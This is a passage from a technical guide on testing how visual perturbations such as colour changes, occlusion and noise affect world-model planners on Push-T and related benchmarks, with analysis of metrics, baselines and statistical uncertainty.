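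The documentation and the paper differ on two points. In the paper, Maes and colleagues list random shift among the wrappers that redraw at every reset, while the documentation describes a new shift at every call. The paper also offers salt-and-pepper noise as an alternative to Gaussian noise, but the documentation describes only Gaussian noise. Anyone repeating a published test should therefore record the library version and check a few frames by eye.

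A visual wrapper changes only the image, so it always passes the replay check from the first section. But it can remove information the planner needs. If a black rectangle covers the pusher for the whole episode, no training could enable an encoder to recover what is hidden. Greyscale could cause a similar problem on Push-T if the block and the green landmark became nearly the same grey.

Image wrappers imitate changes that arise inside the camera more realistically than changes in the scene. Noise, blur, low resolution and missing colour can all arise in a camera, so it is reasonable to simulate them by processing the finished image. Colour jitter imitates wrong exposure or white balance fairly well, because these affect the whole picture by the same rule. Moving a lamp, however, darkens one side of the block, throws a shadow across the table and shifts the bright spot on anything shiny.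 Colour jitter can't reproduce these effects because it has no information about where the surfaces are. For the same reason, shifting the frame by a few pixels produces no parallax, the effect by which near objects move further across the picture than distant ones when the camera moves.

Chroma keying, the method behind green screens in film, selects pixels by colour, regardless of which object they belong to. If the chosen colour also appears on the block, part of the video will show through the block. Push-T's plain canvas suits the method, but an exact colour match leaves a thin pale outline where the simulator has blended the block's edge with the canvas. Raising the tolerance removes the outline but can also remove parts of objects with a similar colour.

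Random convolution alters the picture more thoroughly, replacing each pixel with a random mixture of its neighbours' colour channels. Colours and fine texture change, but large shapes survive. Like random shift and cutout, it is also useful for augmenting training data, and the documentation recommends the wrappers for both training and testing. If a model trained with one of them, testing it with the same wrapper does not expose it to an unfamiliar kind of change.

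### A short test script

The following script, adapted from examples by Maes and colleagues, tests a planner on Push-T with a new canvas colour in each episode and two black rectangles over the image. `model` must already be a trained world model.

```python
from functools import partial
import stable_worldmodel as swm
from stable_worldmodel.wrapper.visual import OcclusionWrapper

world = swm.World(
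    "swm/PushT-v1", num_envs=8, image_shape=(224, 224),
    max_episode_steps=50,
    extra_wrappers=[partial(OcclusionWrapper, num_patches=2)],
)
planner = swm.solver.CEMSolver(model=model, num_samples=300)
world.set_policy(swm.policy.MPCPolicy(planner))
results = world.evaluate(
    episodes=50, seed=0,
    options={"variation": ["background.color"]},
)
print(results["success_rate"])
```

The first three lines load the library, the wrapper and `partial`, a Python helper that prepares a function with some of its arguments filled in. The next statement opens eight copies of Push-T, sets the frame size to 224 by 224 pixels and limits each episode to 50 steps. Its `extra_wrappers` argument takes a list of functions that create wrappers, which is why the script needs `partial`. The library applies them in order.

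`CEMSolver` sets up the planning search with 300 candidate action sequences per round. For this search, the library requires the model to have only a `get_cost` method, which returns a predicted cost for each candidate. `MPCPolicy` turns the planner into a policy, and `set_policy` attaches it to the world, which then gets an action from the policy at every step.

The call to `evaluate` runs 50 episodes from a fixed random seed. Its `options` argument makes the simulator draw a new canvas colour at every reset. To use a single colour throughout, the tester supplies it under a second key, `variation_values`, for example `{"background.color": [0.1, 0.2, 0.9]}` for a strong blue. The last line prints the success rate, and the results also contain each episode's outcome and the seeds.

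The script changes the canvas colour and covers part of the image at the same time. To separate the two effects, the tester would run it four times: with neither change, with only the colour, with only the rectangles, and with both. All four runs should use the same problems, but a shared seed may not ensure this, because picking a random colour could alter the random numbers that later determine the starting position. The library's other evaluation mode avoids this difficulty by taking each start and goal from a recorded trajectory. Every goal is reachable because the recorded agent reached it. The tester specifies which recordings to use, the starting frame and how many steps later the goal lies. Maes and colleagues ran their Push-T tests in this mode, with goals 25 steps after the start.

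### Constant and changing perturbations

A perturbation that stays constant through an episode can produce the same encoding error at every observation, so replanning may not correct it. In the wallpaper example, a constant offset of 0.4 left the robot permanently short of its goal. If the perturbation changes with every frame, the error differs from one plan to the next, and an agent that replans often can correct some of the damage. In the Push-T tests, however, the agent plans from only two observations, so it has little opportunity to do this.

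Perturbations that change between frames cause a separate problem for models that use several past frames to estimate motion. A constant four-pixel shift to the left leaves the differences between frames correct, but a shift that changes with every frame makes the block appear to jump. At the default setting, the shift can differ between successive frames by up to eight pixels in either direction, about a tenth of the width of the library's default 84-pixel image. On Push-T, where a few pixels separate a push from a miss, the predictor could easily treat this as real movement. The paper and the documentation disagree about when the shift changes, so they describe two quite different tests.

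The library makes it easy to isolate the effect of timing, because occlusion, cutout and moving patch all draw the same kind of rectangle. If the tester matches the number, size and colour of the rectangles, the only difference is that occlusion keeps them still, cutout makes them jump about and moving patch makes them drift. Each predictor step on Push-T covers five simulator steps, so a patch moving at the default two pixels per simulator step travels up to 10 pixels between the frames in the model's history and up to 50 pixels between plans.

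Timing can distort a test in two other ways. A chroma-key video advances with every rendered frame, so rendering extra frames to record the test also speeds up the background. The strength of `NoiseWrapper` can also follow a schedule, such as a linear rise from 0 to 25 over 10,000 steps. This may be useful in training, but in a test it combines many noise levels in one success rate, so a constant level is easier to interpret.

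### The goal image

A changed background can do much less harm when it also appears in the goal image, as in the wallpaper example. A tester therefore needs to know whether a perturbation changes the current observation, the goal image or both.

The visual wrappers in stable-worldmodel appear to leave the goal image unchanged. According to the library's documentation, they alter the frames that the environment renders and the entries whose names begin with `pixels`. The goal image has its own entry, `goal`, with separate resizing and an optional transform. The documentation does not state outright that the wrappers leave the goal image unchanged, so a tester who relies on this should save a wrapped frame and the goal image from one episode and compare them. If the goal image is unchanged, the planner in a greyscale test has to match a grey view of the scene to a full-colour goal, and in an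 occlusion test it has to match a partly covered scene to an unobstructed one.

When a tester changes the simulator's colour settings, the colours in the goal image depend on where the goal comes from. A goal from an ordinary recording shows the ordinary white canvas, even if the live canvas is red. If the tester makes new recordings with varied colours, each recording keeps its colours throughout, so its start and goal frames match, but the live simulator has to be set to the same colours. For their tests that changed one colour at a time, Maes and colleagues specify the source of the trajectories and the number of steps to the goal, but not the canvas colour in the goal image.

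Both versions occur in practice. A warehouse robot might work from a goal photograph taken before the lamps were replaced, or from one taken afterwards. The first case tests whether the model can match pictures that differ in appearance, and the second tests whether it can still plan when both pictures look unfamiliar. To run the second case with an image transform, the tester can put the same function in the library's two slots, one for live frames and one for goals. The function should have fixed parameters, because random parameters would be drawn separately for each picture.

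Push-T's `goal` group appears to refer to the green landmark on the canvas, which Maes and colleagues call the anchor in their results, rather than to the goal image.

### Earlier benchmarks

Researchers had been adding visual distractions to simulated tasks for years before this library appeared. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Amy Zhang, Yuxin Wu and Joelle Pineau replaced the plain backgrounds of Atari games and MuJoCo tasks with natural video. With chroma keying, researchers can now run the same kind of test in any environment with a uniform background.

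*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), by Austin Stone and colleagues, extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated movement and balancing tasks. It varies the colours of objects, the background (taken from real video) and the position of the camera, each at easy, medium and hard levels. Testers can keep these fixed throughout an episode (the static version) or have the video play, the colours drift and the camera move (the dynamic version).

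The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, uses tasks from the same suite but focuses more on separating training from testing. The agent trains in the ordinary environment and is then tested with either random colours or video backgrounds, each at an easy and a hard level. The hard video level also removes the floor, which provides a visual reference for how the body is moving. DMC-VB (2024), by Joseph Ortiz and colleagues, provides recordings for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. The recordings cover movement and navigation tasks with no distractors, static distractors or moving distractors, and come from agents of differing skill.

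Maes and colleagues object that these benchmarks are each tied to a particular family of environments and vary only appearance. Varying only appearance is an advantage for studying visual change, because a low score cannot be due to altered friction or a larger block. But most of this work concerned agents that learn from rewards and never see a goal image. Its difficulty levels therefore don't indicate whether the goal image should be changed too, and a setting labelled "hard" for a walking robot may not be hard for a planner that compares two views of a table.

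### Single changes on a real robot

On a real robot there is no variation space, and the experimenter has to change the room by hand. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, did this with a Franka arm in four tabletop scenes with ten tasks between them, such as putting a spoon in a pot or closing a laptop. Starting from the ordinary set-up, they made six changes, one at a time, and kept the instruction and the target object the same:

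- they moved the target object about 10 cm in a fixed direction;
- they placed extra objects, including cubes and fruit, on the table;
- they switched off the room light;
- they covered the table with a cloth, the same one in every trial;
- they moved the camera to a second fixed viewpoint;
- they started the arm from a different fixed pose.

Before each trial, the researchers returned the objects to prescribed positions. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the task and the result was stable. They ran 30 trials for each combination of task and setting. With ten tasks, six changes and the ordinary set-up, that comes to about 2,000 real trials per policy, which is why such studies are rare and usually include only one version of each change. A study with one tablecloth and one lighting change cannot establish how a policy copes with tablecloths in general or at what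 point the room becomes too dark.

The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that acts without a planner, so its scores don't carry over to world models, but they do illustrate why it is useful to test changes separately. After fine-tuning on real demonstrations alone, the policy succeeded in an average of 32.7% of ordinary trials. Its success rate was 29.0% with extra objects, 26.3% with the light off and 25.7% with the tablecloth. Each average comes from about 300 trials, so chance could explain the drop with extra objects and possibly the other two. Success fell to 13.3% with the new camera viewpoint, 16.7% with the object moved and 5.7% with the different arm pose. The last two are changes in the physical starting state, not in appearance, and a single "robustness" score would have mixed their effects with those of the light and the tablecloth.

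Changing only the appearance of a real scene is also harder. A simulator can recolour a table without affecting anything else, but a real tablecloth may change how easily a plate slides, and fruit on the table may block the arm. The replay check would detect some of these side effects.

A compromise is to rebuild the real scene in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct one from a single photograph, with solid objects in the working area and a separate visual layer for the room behind it, so they can vary light, texture and camera in software. On the ten unperturbed tasks, success rates in the reconstructed scenes correlated at 0.887 with those on the real robot. That is encouraging for comparing tasks, but it does not show that switching off a simulated lamp lowers success rates as much as switching off the real one.

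## What to measure, and against which baseline

An experimenter can measure the effect of a visual perturbation in the latent state, the prediction or the task outcome. These measurements often lead to different conclusions, since a large change inside the model may not affect task success. A 20% success rate under perturbation may be a sharp drop, or it may match the model's ordinary performance on difficult goals.

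### Measures inside the model

*Encoder displacement* is the size of the encoding error, $\lVert E(\tilde o) - E(o) \rVert$. Computing it requires two images of the same physical state, one with the perturbation and one without, which a simulator can render. Its scale varies between models, since one model's latent states may lie ten times as far apart as another's. Comparing models therefore requires dividing each displacement by a typical distance in the same model's latent space, such as the average change in the encoding over five steps of ordinary movement. Zero displacement does not prove that an encoder is good, because a collapsed encoder, which maps every image to the same point, also has zero displacement.

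*Multi-step prediction error* compares a rollout with what the camera later records. The encoder processes the perturbed image at time $t$, the predictor applies the next $H$ actions to give $\hat s_{t+H}$, and the error is the distance to the encoding of the perturbed image that actually followed:

$$\lVert \hat s_{t+H} - E(\tilde o_{t+H}) \rVert .$$

A robot can compute this during operation because the calculation needs no unperturbed images. In a simulator, the experimenter can instead use the unperturbed future $E(o_{t+H})$ as the target, but the result then includes the displacement in the encoder's output as well as the prediction error.

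A *probe* is a small regression that recovers the true physical state from a frozen model's latent state, like the linear layer Sobal and colleagues used to locate the dots. For a perturbation test, the experimenter fits the probe on ordinary images, applies it to perturbed ones, and reports the error in physical units such as pixels or degrees. Fitting a new probe on perturbed images instead tests whether the latent state still contains the information in any form. The predictor and the goal cost are not refitted for perturbed images, so the probe fitted on ordinary images matches how they are used more closely.

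The robot and wallpaper example shows how these measures can diverge. The table covers three ways the wallpaper could affect the model. The robot starts at a distance of 1 from its goal, the goal image shows the old wall, and the prediction error is for an action of length 1.

| Effect of the wallpaper | Encoder displacement | Prediction error | Probe error in position | Distance from goal after two plans |
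|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background value changes | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background value changes and position reads 0.4 too high | 3.03 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Background value changes and predictor underestimates movement by a fifth | 3.00 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |

Encoder displacement is nearly the same for a harmless change as for a harmful one. Prediction error is zero in the case with the worst outcome, because the encoder's errors on the start and the result are equal and cancel. The probe detects that offset but not the faulty predictor. An experimenter therefore needs at least a probe and a prediction error to locate the damage, and still needs to test performance on the task itself.

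### Success rate, degradation and retention

The success rate measures what the user cares about, but models differ in how well they do before anything changes. To allow for this, researchers often divide by the unperturbed score. If $p_0$ is the success rate without the perturbation and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{relative degradation} = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0} = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

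Comparing models by the share of their success rate they retain makes sense when they start from similar scores, but it can make a weak model look robust. Maes and colleagues changed the colour of the block in Push-T, using starts and goals from random-policy recordings. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 20% to 18% and LeWorldModel's from 50.8% to 22%. DINO-WM retained 90% of its success rate and LeWorldModel only 43%, which makes DINO-WM look about twice as robust, although it solved slightly fewer of the problems with the recoloured block. An agent that ignores the camera and pushes at random retains 100% of its success rate under every visual perturbation.

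Ratios of small counts are also very uncertain. If DINO-WM's two success rates each come from 50 episodes, they correspond to 10 successes and 9. A standard approximation for the ratio of two independent rates then gives its retention a 95% interval of about 40% to 200%, so the data are compatible with a loss of more than half and with no loss.

Some goals may need little or no skill to reach. A random pusher can spend 25 steps without touching the block, so the goal image differs from the start only in the pusher's position. Experimenters can estimate the success rate achievable without skill by running random or zero actions on the same problems. If that baseline were 15%, a fall from 20% to 18% would reduce the model's success rate by a tenth but its advantage over the baseline by two-fifths.

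The choice of unperturbed score matters even more than the formula. On goals from expert recordings, Maes and colleagues measured 94% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM. Scores with the recoloured block are 72 and 74 percentage points lower, respectively, but most of that drop comes from a change in goals. Changing the goals alone, with the original colours, lowers the score by 43 points for LeWorldModel and 72 for DINO-WM, so the colour change accounts for only the remaining 29 and 2 points.

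### Does prediction error predict success?

Prediction error is cheaper to measure than success, since it needs no planning, so it would be convenient if one could stand in for the other. Maes and colleagues examined this on Push-T with LeWorldModel and PLDM. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four regimes:

- expert recordings from the training set;
- expert recordings held out from training;
- recordings of a random policy;
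- random-policy recordings with all the factors of variation changed, including colour, shape, size and background.

Maes and colleagues computed the mean squared prediction error for each trajectory, then plotted successful and failed episodes as separate distributions. The errors rose as the regimes moved further from the training data. Within each regime, however, the distributions for successes and failures largely overlapped for both models. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of planning failures.

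The overlap was found among episodes within one regime. Across regimes, error and success do seem to be related, since LeWorldModel has larger errors and solves far fewer goals on random-policy recordings than on expert ones. If all 1,024 trajectories were pooled, error would probably correlate with failure simply because it helps to identify the regime. A high average error over many episodes can therefore be a useful sign that conditions have changed, even if the error in a single episode does little to predict whether that episode will fail.

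The conclusion about causes is stronger than the data support. Moving to a less familiar regime raised both the prediction error and the failure rate, so the experiment cannot show that unfamiliar inputs cause failures through something other than prediction error. The overlap in error between successes and failures could also reflect the choice of error measure. Squared error includes error common to all candidate action sequences, which need not affect their ranking. Measuring only the error that differs between candidates might separate successes from failures much better. Some problems are also harder than others regardless of the model's error, which obscures any relation between error and failure.

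Maes and colleagues also do not state whether they rolled the model forward with the recorded actions or with those the planner chose. If they used the recorded actions, the error measures how well the model predicts the results of actions the planner did not choose. Its predictions may have been much worse for the planner's own actions, so the overlap would be unsurprising. Errors on the planned actions would be more informative, but contact would complicate them. When the pusher misses the block, the task fails but the nearly still scene is easy to predict, while a delicate push that solves the task may be hard to predict. Computing the error on both sets of actions for the same episodes would show whether the overlap depends on which actions were used.

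The regime with all the variations changes sizes and shapes as well as appearance, so its larger errors may not come from the change in appearance. It may also contain too few successful episodes to reveal a modest difference in their distribution. At a success rate of 10%, for example, that distribution would include only about 26 trajectories.

### Prediction, simulation and real flight

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) compared prediction error, simulated success and real flights for the same four world models. They trained these Dreamer-type models to fly a quadrotor past obstacles using depth images, which record distances instead of colours. The simulated room always held five upright panels. One model trained with the panels in a single fixed layout, one with five fixed layouts, one with positions spread evenly over the room, and one with fully random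 positions.

To test prediction, they gave each model one second of real observations from held-out recordings, let it predict the rest, and computed the squared error of the predicted observations. They then trained a policy inside each model and ran it for 200 simulated episodes in each environment, one of which had ten randomly placed obstacles. They also flew each policy three times through a real L-shaped corridor that contained industrial objects instead of panels. The table gives the results, with prediction errors measured before policy training.

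| Training layouts | Prediction error, random layouts | Success, own training layouts | Success, random layouts | Success, ten obstacles | Real L-shaped corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 3.07 | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Five fixed | 3.56 | 88.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 |
| Evenly spread | 2.50 | 92.5% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Fully random | 1.47 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 |

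The policy with the best score in its own training environment was the only one to fail in the corridor. Its success rate on random layouts, at least 13 points below the others, was a better warning. Prediction error was less reliable, because the model trained on five layouts had the largest error, yet its policy completed every flight. Prediction error also did not identify the best policy in simulation. The fully random model predicted best across the environments, but the policy from the evenly spread layouts had the highest success rates overall. Zanatta and colleagues describe the two measures as related but not equivalent.

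The 12 flights in the corridor are thin evidence about transfer. If three failures had fallen on them at random, all three would have landed on the same policy about once in 55 cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fixed-layout policy's failure, but there are too few flights to rank the other three policies. The study also tested a shift in geometry, not appearance, and its policies acted without a planner, but its method of comparison still applies. Zanatta and colleagues compare models mainly on the same evaluation environment, because comparing each model on its own training environment would change both the model and the difficulty of the test at once.

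They also computed structural similarity, an image measure that depends more on local patterns than on exact pixel values. In some predictions the walls and edges were in the right places but all the depths were wrong, so the squared error was large but the structural similarity was high. This resembles a latent error shared by all candidates.

### Convincing pictures and correct ones

People often judge video-generating models by how good their predictions look. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-looking predictions help an agent. In its platform, a policy proposes several action plans, a world model generates the images each plan would lead to, and another module uses these images to choose a plan. The platform was applied to four kinds of task: recognising a partly hidden object by moving around it, navigating to the viewpoint in a goal image, exploring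 a building to answer questions, and manipulating objects with a robot arm.

For object recognition, high ratings of a model's images by automatic predictors of aesthetic and technical quality did not guarantee success over 551 episodes. What the paper calls controllability was a better guide. It is a form of prediction accuracy, measured by how closely the predicted images resemble the true ones under a learned measure of perceptual similarity. This finding is compatible with the weak relation between error and success on Push-T because it concerns differences between whole models rather than between single episodes.

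Training on data from the target environments, including the actions, improved both controllability and success. For the 14-billion-parameter video model Wan2.1, success rose from 58.3% to 62.6% in recognition and from 38.2% to 45.1% in goal-image navigation. This training also exposed the models to the simulator's appearance, so the results don't isolate the effect of controllability.

How much a world model helped in these tests also depended on how well the agent performed without it. In manipulation, adding the same fine-tuned video model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7% when a diffusion policy proposed the actions, but only from 44.5% to 46.5% when a vision-language model did. The tests used four tasks with 50 episodes each, so the smaller gain is about four episodes in 200 and could easily be due to chance.

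Zhang and colleagues did not test changes in appearance, and their similarity measure would need to be used carefully in such a test. A model that correctly predicts how a cup moves but blurs the pattern of a new tablecloth would score lower, even though the blur doesn't affect the task.

### A test protocol

To measure the effect of one visual change on planning, an experimenter can proceed as follows.

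1. Choose a fixed set of starts and goals, and measure the success rate on it without the perturbation.
2. Change one factor of appearance and run the same problems again, with the same number of candidates, search rounds and steps.
3. Record whether the goal image contains the change, and run the replay check.
4. Repeat the unperturbed run with different random numbers in the planner, to see how many outcomes change by chance.
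5. Report both success rates with intervals and, if a ratio is useful, give it alongside them.

The published Push-T results do not fully meet the first condition. The perturbed rates are all even percentages, as 50 episodes would give, but LeWorldModel's unperturbed rate is 50.8%, which 50 episodes cannot produce. A result of 130 successes in 256 would round to 50.8%, and Maes and colleagues used 256 trajectories in the error experiment. The unperturbed score therefore probably comes from a different or larger set of problems. The two sets may be equally difficult on average, in which case the comparison is fair but noisier than necessary.

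Success rates measured over 50 episodes are imprecise, so confidence intervals matter. Nine successes in 50 give a rate of 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%. Eleven successes give 22%, with an interval of about 13% to 35%. A four-point difference between two models tested on 50 episodes each therefore does not show that one is better. Near a rate of 50%, the interval extends about 13 points in each direction with 50 episodes and 5 points with 400.

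Testing a model on the same problems before and after a change gives more information from the same number of episodes, provided that the experimenter records the outcome of each problem. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 problems before a change of colour and 9 afterwards. It may have solved nine of the original ten again, or it may have failed all ten and solved nine others. In the second case, the colour altered the plans drastically and the similar totals are a coincidence. Comparing the numbers of problems lost and gained with those from the repeated unperturbed run shows how much of the turnover is due to the planner's own randomness.

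The evaluation protocol of Maes and colleagues also includes the time an agent takes to reach the goal, averaged over successful episodes. This average can improve under a harmful perturbation, because if the agent can solve only the easiest problems, its successful episodes will be short. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing times only on problems that the agent solved both with and without the perturbation.

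### How often the agent replans

A success rate depends on both the model and its planning schedule. For example, with 25-step plans and a 50-step limit, the Push-T agent can correct its first plan only once.

The wallpaper robot's predictor underestimates movement by a fifth. If success means coming within 0.05 of the goal, the robot fails after two plans, when it is 0.063 away, and succeeds after three, when it is 0.016 away. A third plan would therefore turn every failure into a success with no change to the model.

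Perturbations that change from image to image behave differently. Suppose that each new image adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the position reading, and that the robot executes a fraction $f$ of each plan before replanning. Its distance from the goal then settles to a spread of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{f}{2-f}} .$$

Executing whole plans gives a spread of $\sigma$, and executing a fifth of each plan gives $\sigma/3$, because the robot in effect averages over several readings. But if it covers only a fifth of the remaining distance with each plan, 11% of the original distance remains after ten plans, the most that fit into 50 steps. Ten plans also require five times as much computation as two.

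Because of this dependence, repeating the test at several replanning intervals can help diagnose a failure. A drop in performance that disappears with frequent replanning probably comes from moderate prediction errors or from noise that varies between images. If the drop remains, a likely cause is a constant encoding error, such as the position offset of 0.4, although a very inaccurate predictor can also make the robot overshoot repeatedly. Papers may report different success rates for the same model because they used different intervals, so a robustness result should always state the interval.

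### Average and worst case

The protocol above measures how a model copes with perturbations that the experimenter selected or drew at random. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared random perturbations with the most harmful ones an optimiser could find. It tested four Dreamer-family agents on ten manipulation tasks and ten balancing, reaching and movement tasks. The optimiser had full access to each agent and could alter every pixel within a small limit. Different versions of the test aimed to disrupt the policy's choice of action, the estimate of future reward, or the latent states and their dynamics.

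The main measure was the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a range of perturbation strengths. Random noise did moderate damage, and optimised perturbations of the same maximum size did far more. The table shows the results for noise and the perturbations aimed at the consistency of the latent dynamics.

| Agent | Manipulation, random noise | Manipulation, optimised | Other control tasks, random noise | Other control tasks, optimised |
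|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.873 | 0.651 | 0.819 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.930 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.382 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.626 | 0.389 | 0.597 | 0.301 |

Testing with random noise alone would have ranked some agents in the wrong order. In manipulation tasks, Dreamer did better than R2-Dreamer under random noise but clearly worse under optimised perturbations.

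The most damaging perturbation targeted the policy in 40 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the reward estimate in 32, and the latent states or dynamics in 8. The table shows that perturbations targeting the latent states or dynamics still did a great deal of harm. A test that used only perturbations targeting the policy would have underestimated the worst case in the other 40 combinations.

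Zhang and colleagues call their measure "clean-normalized", but they divide each score by a fixed maximum for the benchmark rather than by the agent's own unperturbed score. On the balancing, reaching and movement tasks, Dreamer-Pro scored 859 out of 1,000 without perturbation and R2-Dreamer scored 929, so perturbation explains only part of the gap between them. Dividing by each agent's own unperturbed score reduces Dreamer-Pro's deficit relative to R2-Dreamer under the latent-dynamics perturbations from 29% to 23%.

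The timing of the perturbation also mattered. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.607 when the latent-dynamics perturbation affected every frame, 0.763 when it affected the first half of the episode, 0.826 when it affected the second half, and 0.959 when it affected every fourth frame. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early perturbations to errors that persist in the agent's recurrent memory. The cause could also be physical, because a body that falls over early has to recover even if the agent's memory is correct.

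These agents choose actions with a trained policy, so the scores do not apply directly to a planner that searches for actions that bring it close to a goal image. The perturbations are also optimised to do the most damage, unlike the pixel changes caused by a new lamp or tablecloth. Optimised perturbations measure a model's sensitivity to small changes in the worst direction, whereas a new canvas colour is a large change in a direction unrelated to the model's weaknesses. A model may withstand either one and fail under the other.

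For ordinary changes of appearance, an experimenter can apply the same distinction within a realistic set, for example by reporting both the average and the lowest score over ten canvas colours. However, the lowest of several noisy scores is biased downwards. If the true success rate were 50% for all ten colours, the lowest score with 50 episodes per colour would be about 39% on average. The experimenter should therefore test the lowest-scoring colour again on new problems and use the second result as the estimate.

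## Colour, background and distractors in goal-image planning

The most detailed measurements of how a colour change affects planning towards a goal image come from Push-T. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM, all trained on the ordinary scene of a white canvas, blue pusher, grey block and green landmark. They changed one property of the scene at a time and used CEM to plan with each model. On a canvas of a new colour, LeWorldModel and PLDM reached only 6% of their goals. The size of the drop depends on which goals serve as the baseline, which Maes and colleagues changed between two versions of the paper.

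### Results by factor

The table gives the success rates from the May 2026 edition. Starts and goals came from recordings of a random policy. The landmark, the fixed green T, is not part of the task, so all four changes to it affect only its appearance.

| Property changed | What the change affects | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Canvas colour | Appearance | 6% | 6% | 10% |
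| Pusher colour | Appearance | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | Appearance | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Landmark colour | Appearance | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Landmark size | Appearance | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Landmark angle | Appearance | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Landmark position | Appearance | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher size | Appearance and contact | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher shape | Appearance and contact | 26% | 52% | 18% |
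| Block size | Appearance and contact | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Block shape | Appearance and contact | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Pusher angle | Nothing, if the pusher is a plain disc | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Pusher velocity | Starting motion | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Changing the canvas colour lowered the scores of both LeWorldModel and PLDM the most. The rounding suggests that each perturbed score comes from 50 episodes and the unperturbed 50.8% from 256. If so, a score of 6% is three successes, and a gap of a few points between rows is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference between changing the canvas colour and changing the block colour is probably real, since the two models together would have solved 6 of 100 problems with a new canvas colour and 20 of 100 with a new block colour.

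Recolouring the pusher, a small disc, lowered both models' performance at least as much as recolouring the larger block, so the harm did not simply depend on how many pixels changed. Recolouring the irrelevant landmark, which was always green in both encoders' training data, lowered LeWorldModel's performance by 37 points and PLDM's by 41.

PLDM's success rate was 52% when the pusher had a new shape, which is no worse than its score without any changes. When only the pusher's colour changed, the rate was 8%. PLDM therefore seems to identify the pusher more by colour than by shape. LeWorldModel, which has the same architecture but a different training loss, fell to 26% with the new shape, so the finding does not extend to all models of this type.

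LeWorldModel scored 14% and PLDM 22% when the pusher's angle changed. This is hard to explain, because a plain disc looks the same and pushes the block the same way at any angle. Either the simulator draws a mark showing the pusher's orientation, or the perturbed runs differed from the unperturbed run in something besides the named factor. In the second case, the scores from the angle test would be a fairer baseline than 50.8%, and a new canvas colour would account for a loss of only 8 points in LeWorldModel and 16 in PLDM.

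PLDM scored 52% with a new pusher shape, matching its unperturbed score, which is some evidence against a fault common to all the perturbed runs. Comparisons between canvas colours and tests by other groups are better evidence that colour matters.

### Unfamiliar goals and the DINO-WM baseline

The February 2026 edition reported results for DINO-WM alone. In its table, Maes and colleagues compared success rates of 4% to 20% under perturbation with an unperturbed rate of 94%, which came from goals in expert recordings. For goals from random-policy recordings, the text gave a rate of 12% with no change to the scene. Comparing the perturbed rates with the 94% made the model look extremely fragile.

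The May edition repeats all 13 perturbed scores for DINO-WM unchanged. It labels them as results on random-policy goals and gives 20% as the unperturbed rate on those goals. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore present before any visual change. The table below uses the May figures to separate the effect of the goals from that of a new canvas colour.

| | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
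| Expert goals, white canvas | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random-policy goals, white canvas | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random-policy goals, new canvas colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Points lost with the change of goals | 43 | 27 | 72 |
| Further points lost with the change of colour | 45 | 45 | 10 |

At face value, the colour change accounts for about half of LeWorldModel's total drop in performance, nearly two-thirds of PLDM's and an eighth of DINO-WM's. If DINO-WM's baseline is 12%, as in February, the new canvas colour lowered its success rate by only 2 points, and seven of the 13 perturbations appear to have improved its performance. The difference between 12% and 20% could be chance, because it is only four successes in a 50-episode run.

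These results don't show that DINO-WM tolerates new colours, because when a model reaches only a fifth of its goals, its success rate has little room to fall. A proper test would change only the colours and keep the expert goals, on which DINO-WM succeeds 92% of the time, but neither edition reports one.

Unfamiliar goals can also cause failures that have nothing to do with vision. *AnyGoal* (2026) replaced the visual encoder with the true state of the scene, giving the predictor exact task-relevant information, but prediction and planning still got worse when the goals changed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) grouped ordinary Push-T problems, with the usual white canvas, by how well the training data covered them. A pretrained JEPA's success rate was about 18 percentage points lower on the poorly covered problems than on the well covered ones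 (95% interval 2 to 39 points). These experiments do not explain why the change of goals hurt DINO-WM so much more than PLDM.

### Which canvas colours do harm

A single score for "new canvas colour" hides large differences between colours. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on backgrounds from across a colour wheel, with white at the centre and stronger colours towards the edge. Success stayed high near white and towards green, but collapsed towards strong red, blue or purple. Because success varied with the colour, the mere fact that the background changed cannot explain the whole effect.

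A strong blue canvas may partly hide the blue pusher, which would be a problem even for a perfect encoder. But nothing in the ordinary scene is red, so every object should remain visible on a red canvas. The failures on red canvases therefore point to a problem with the model rather than missing information in the image.

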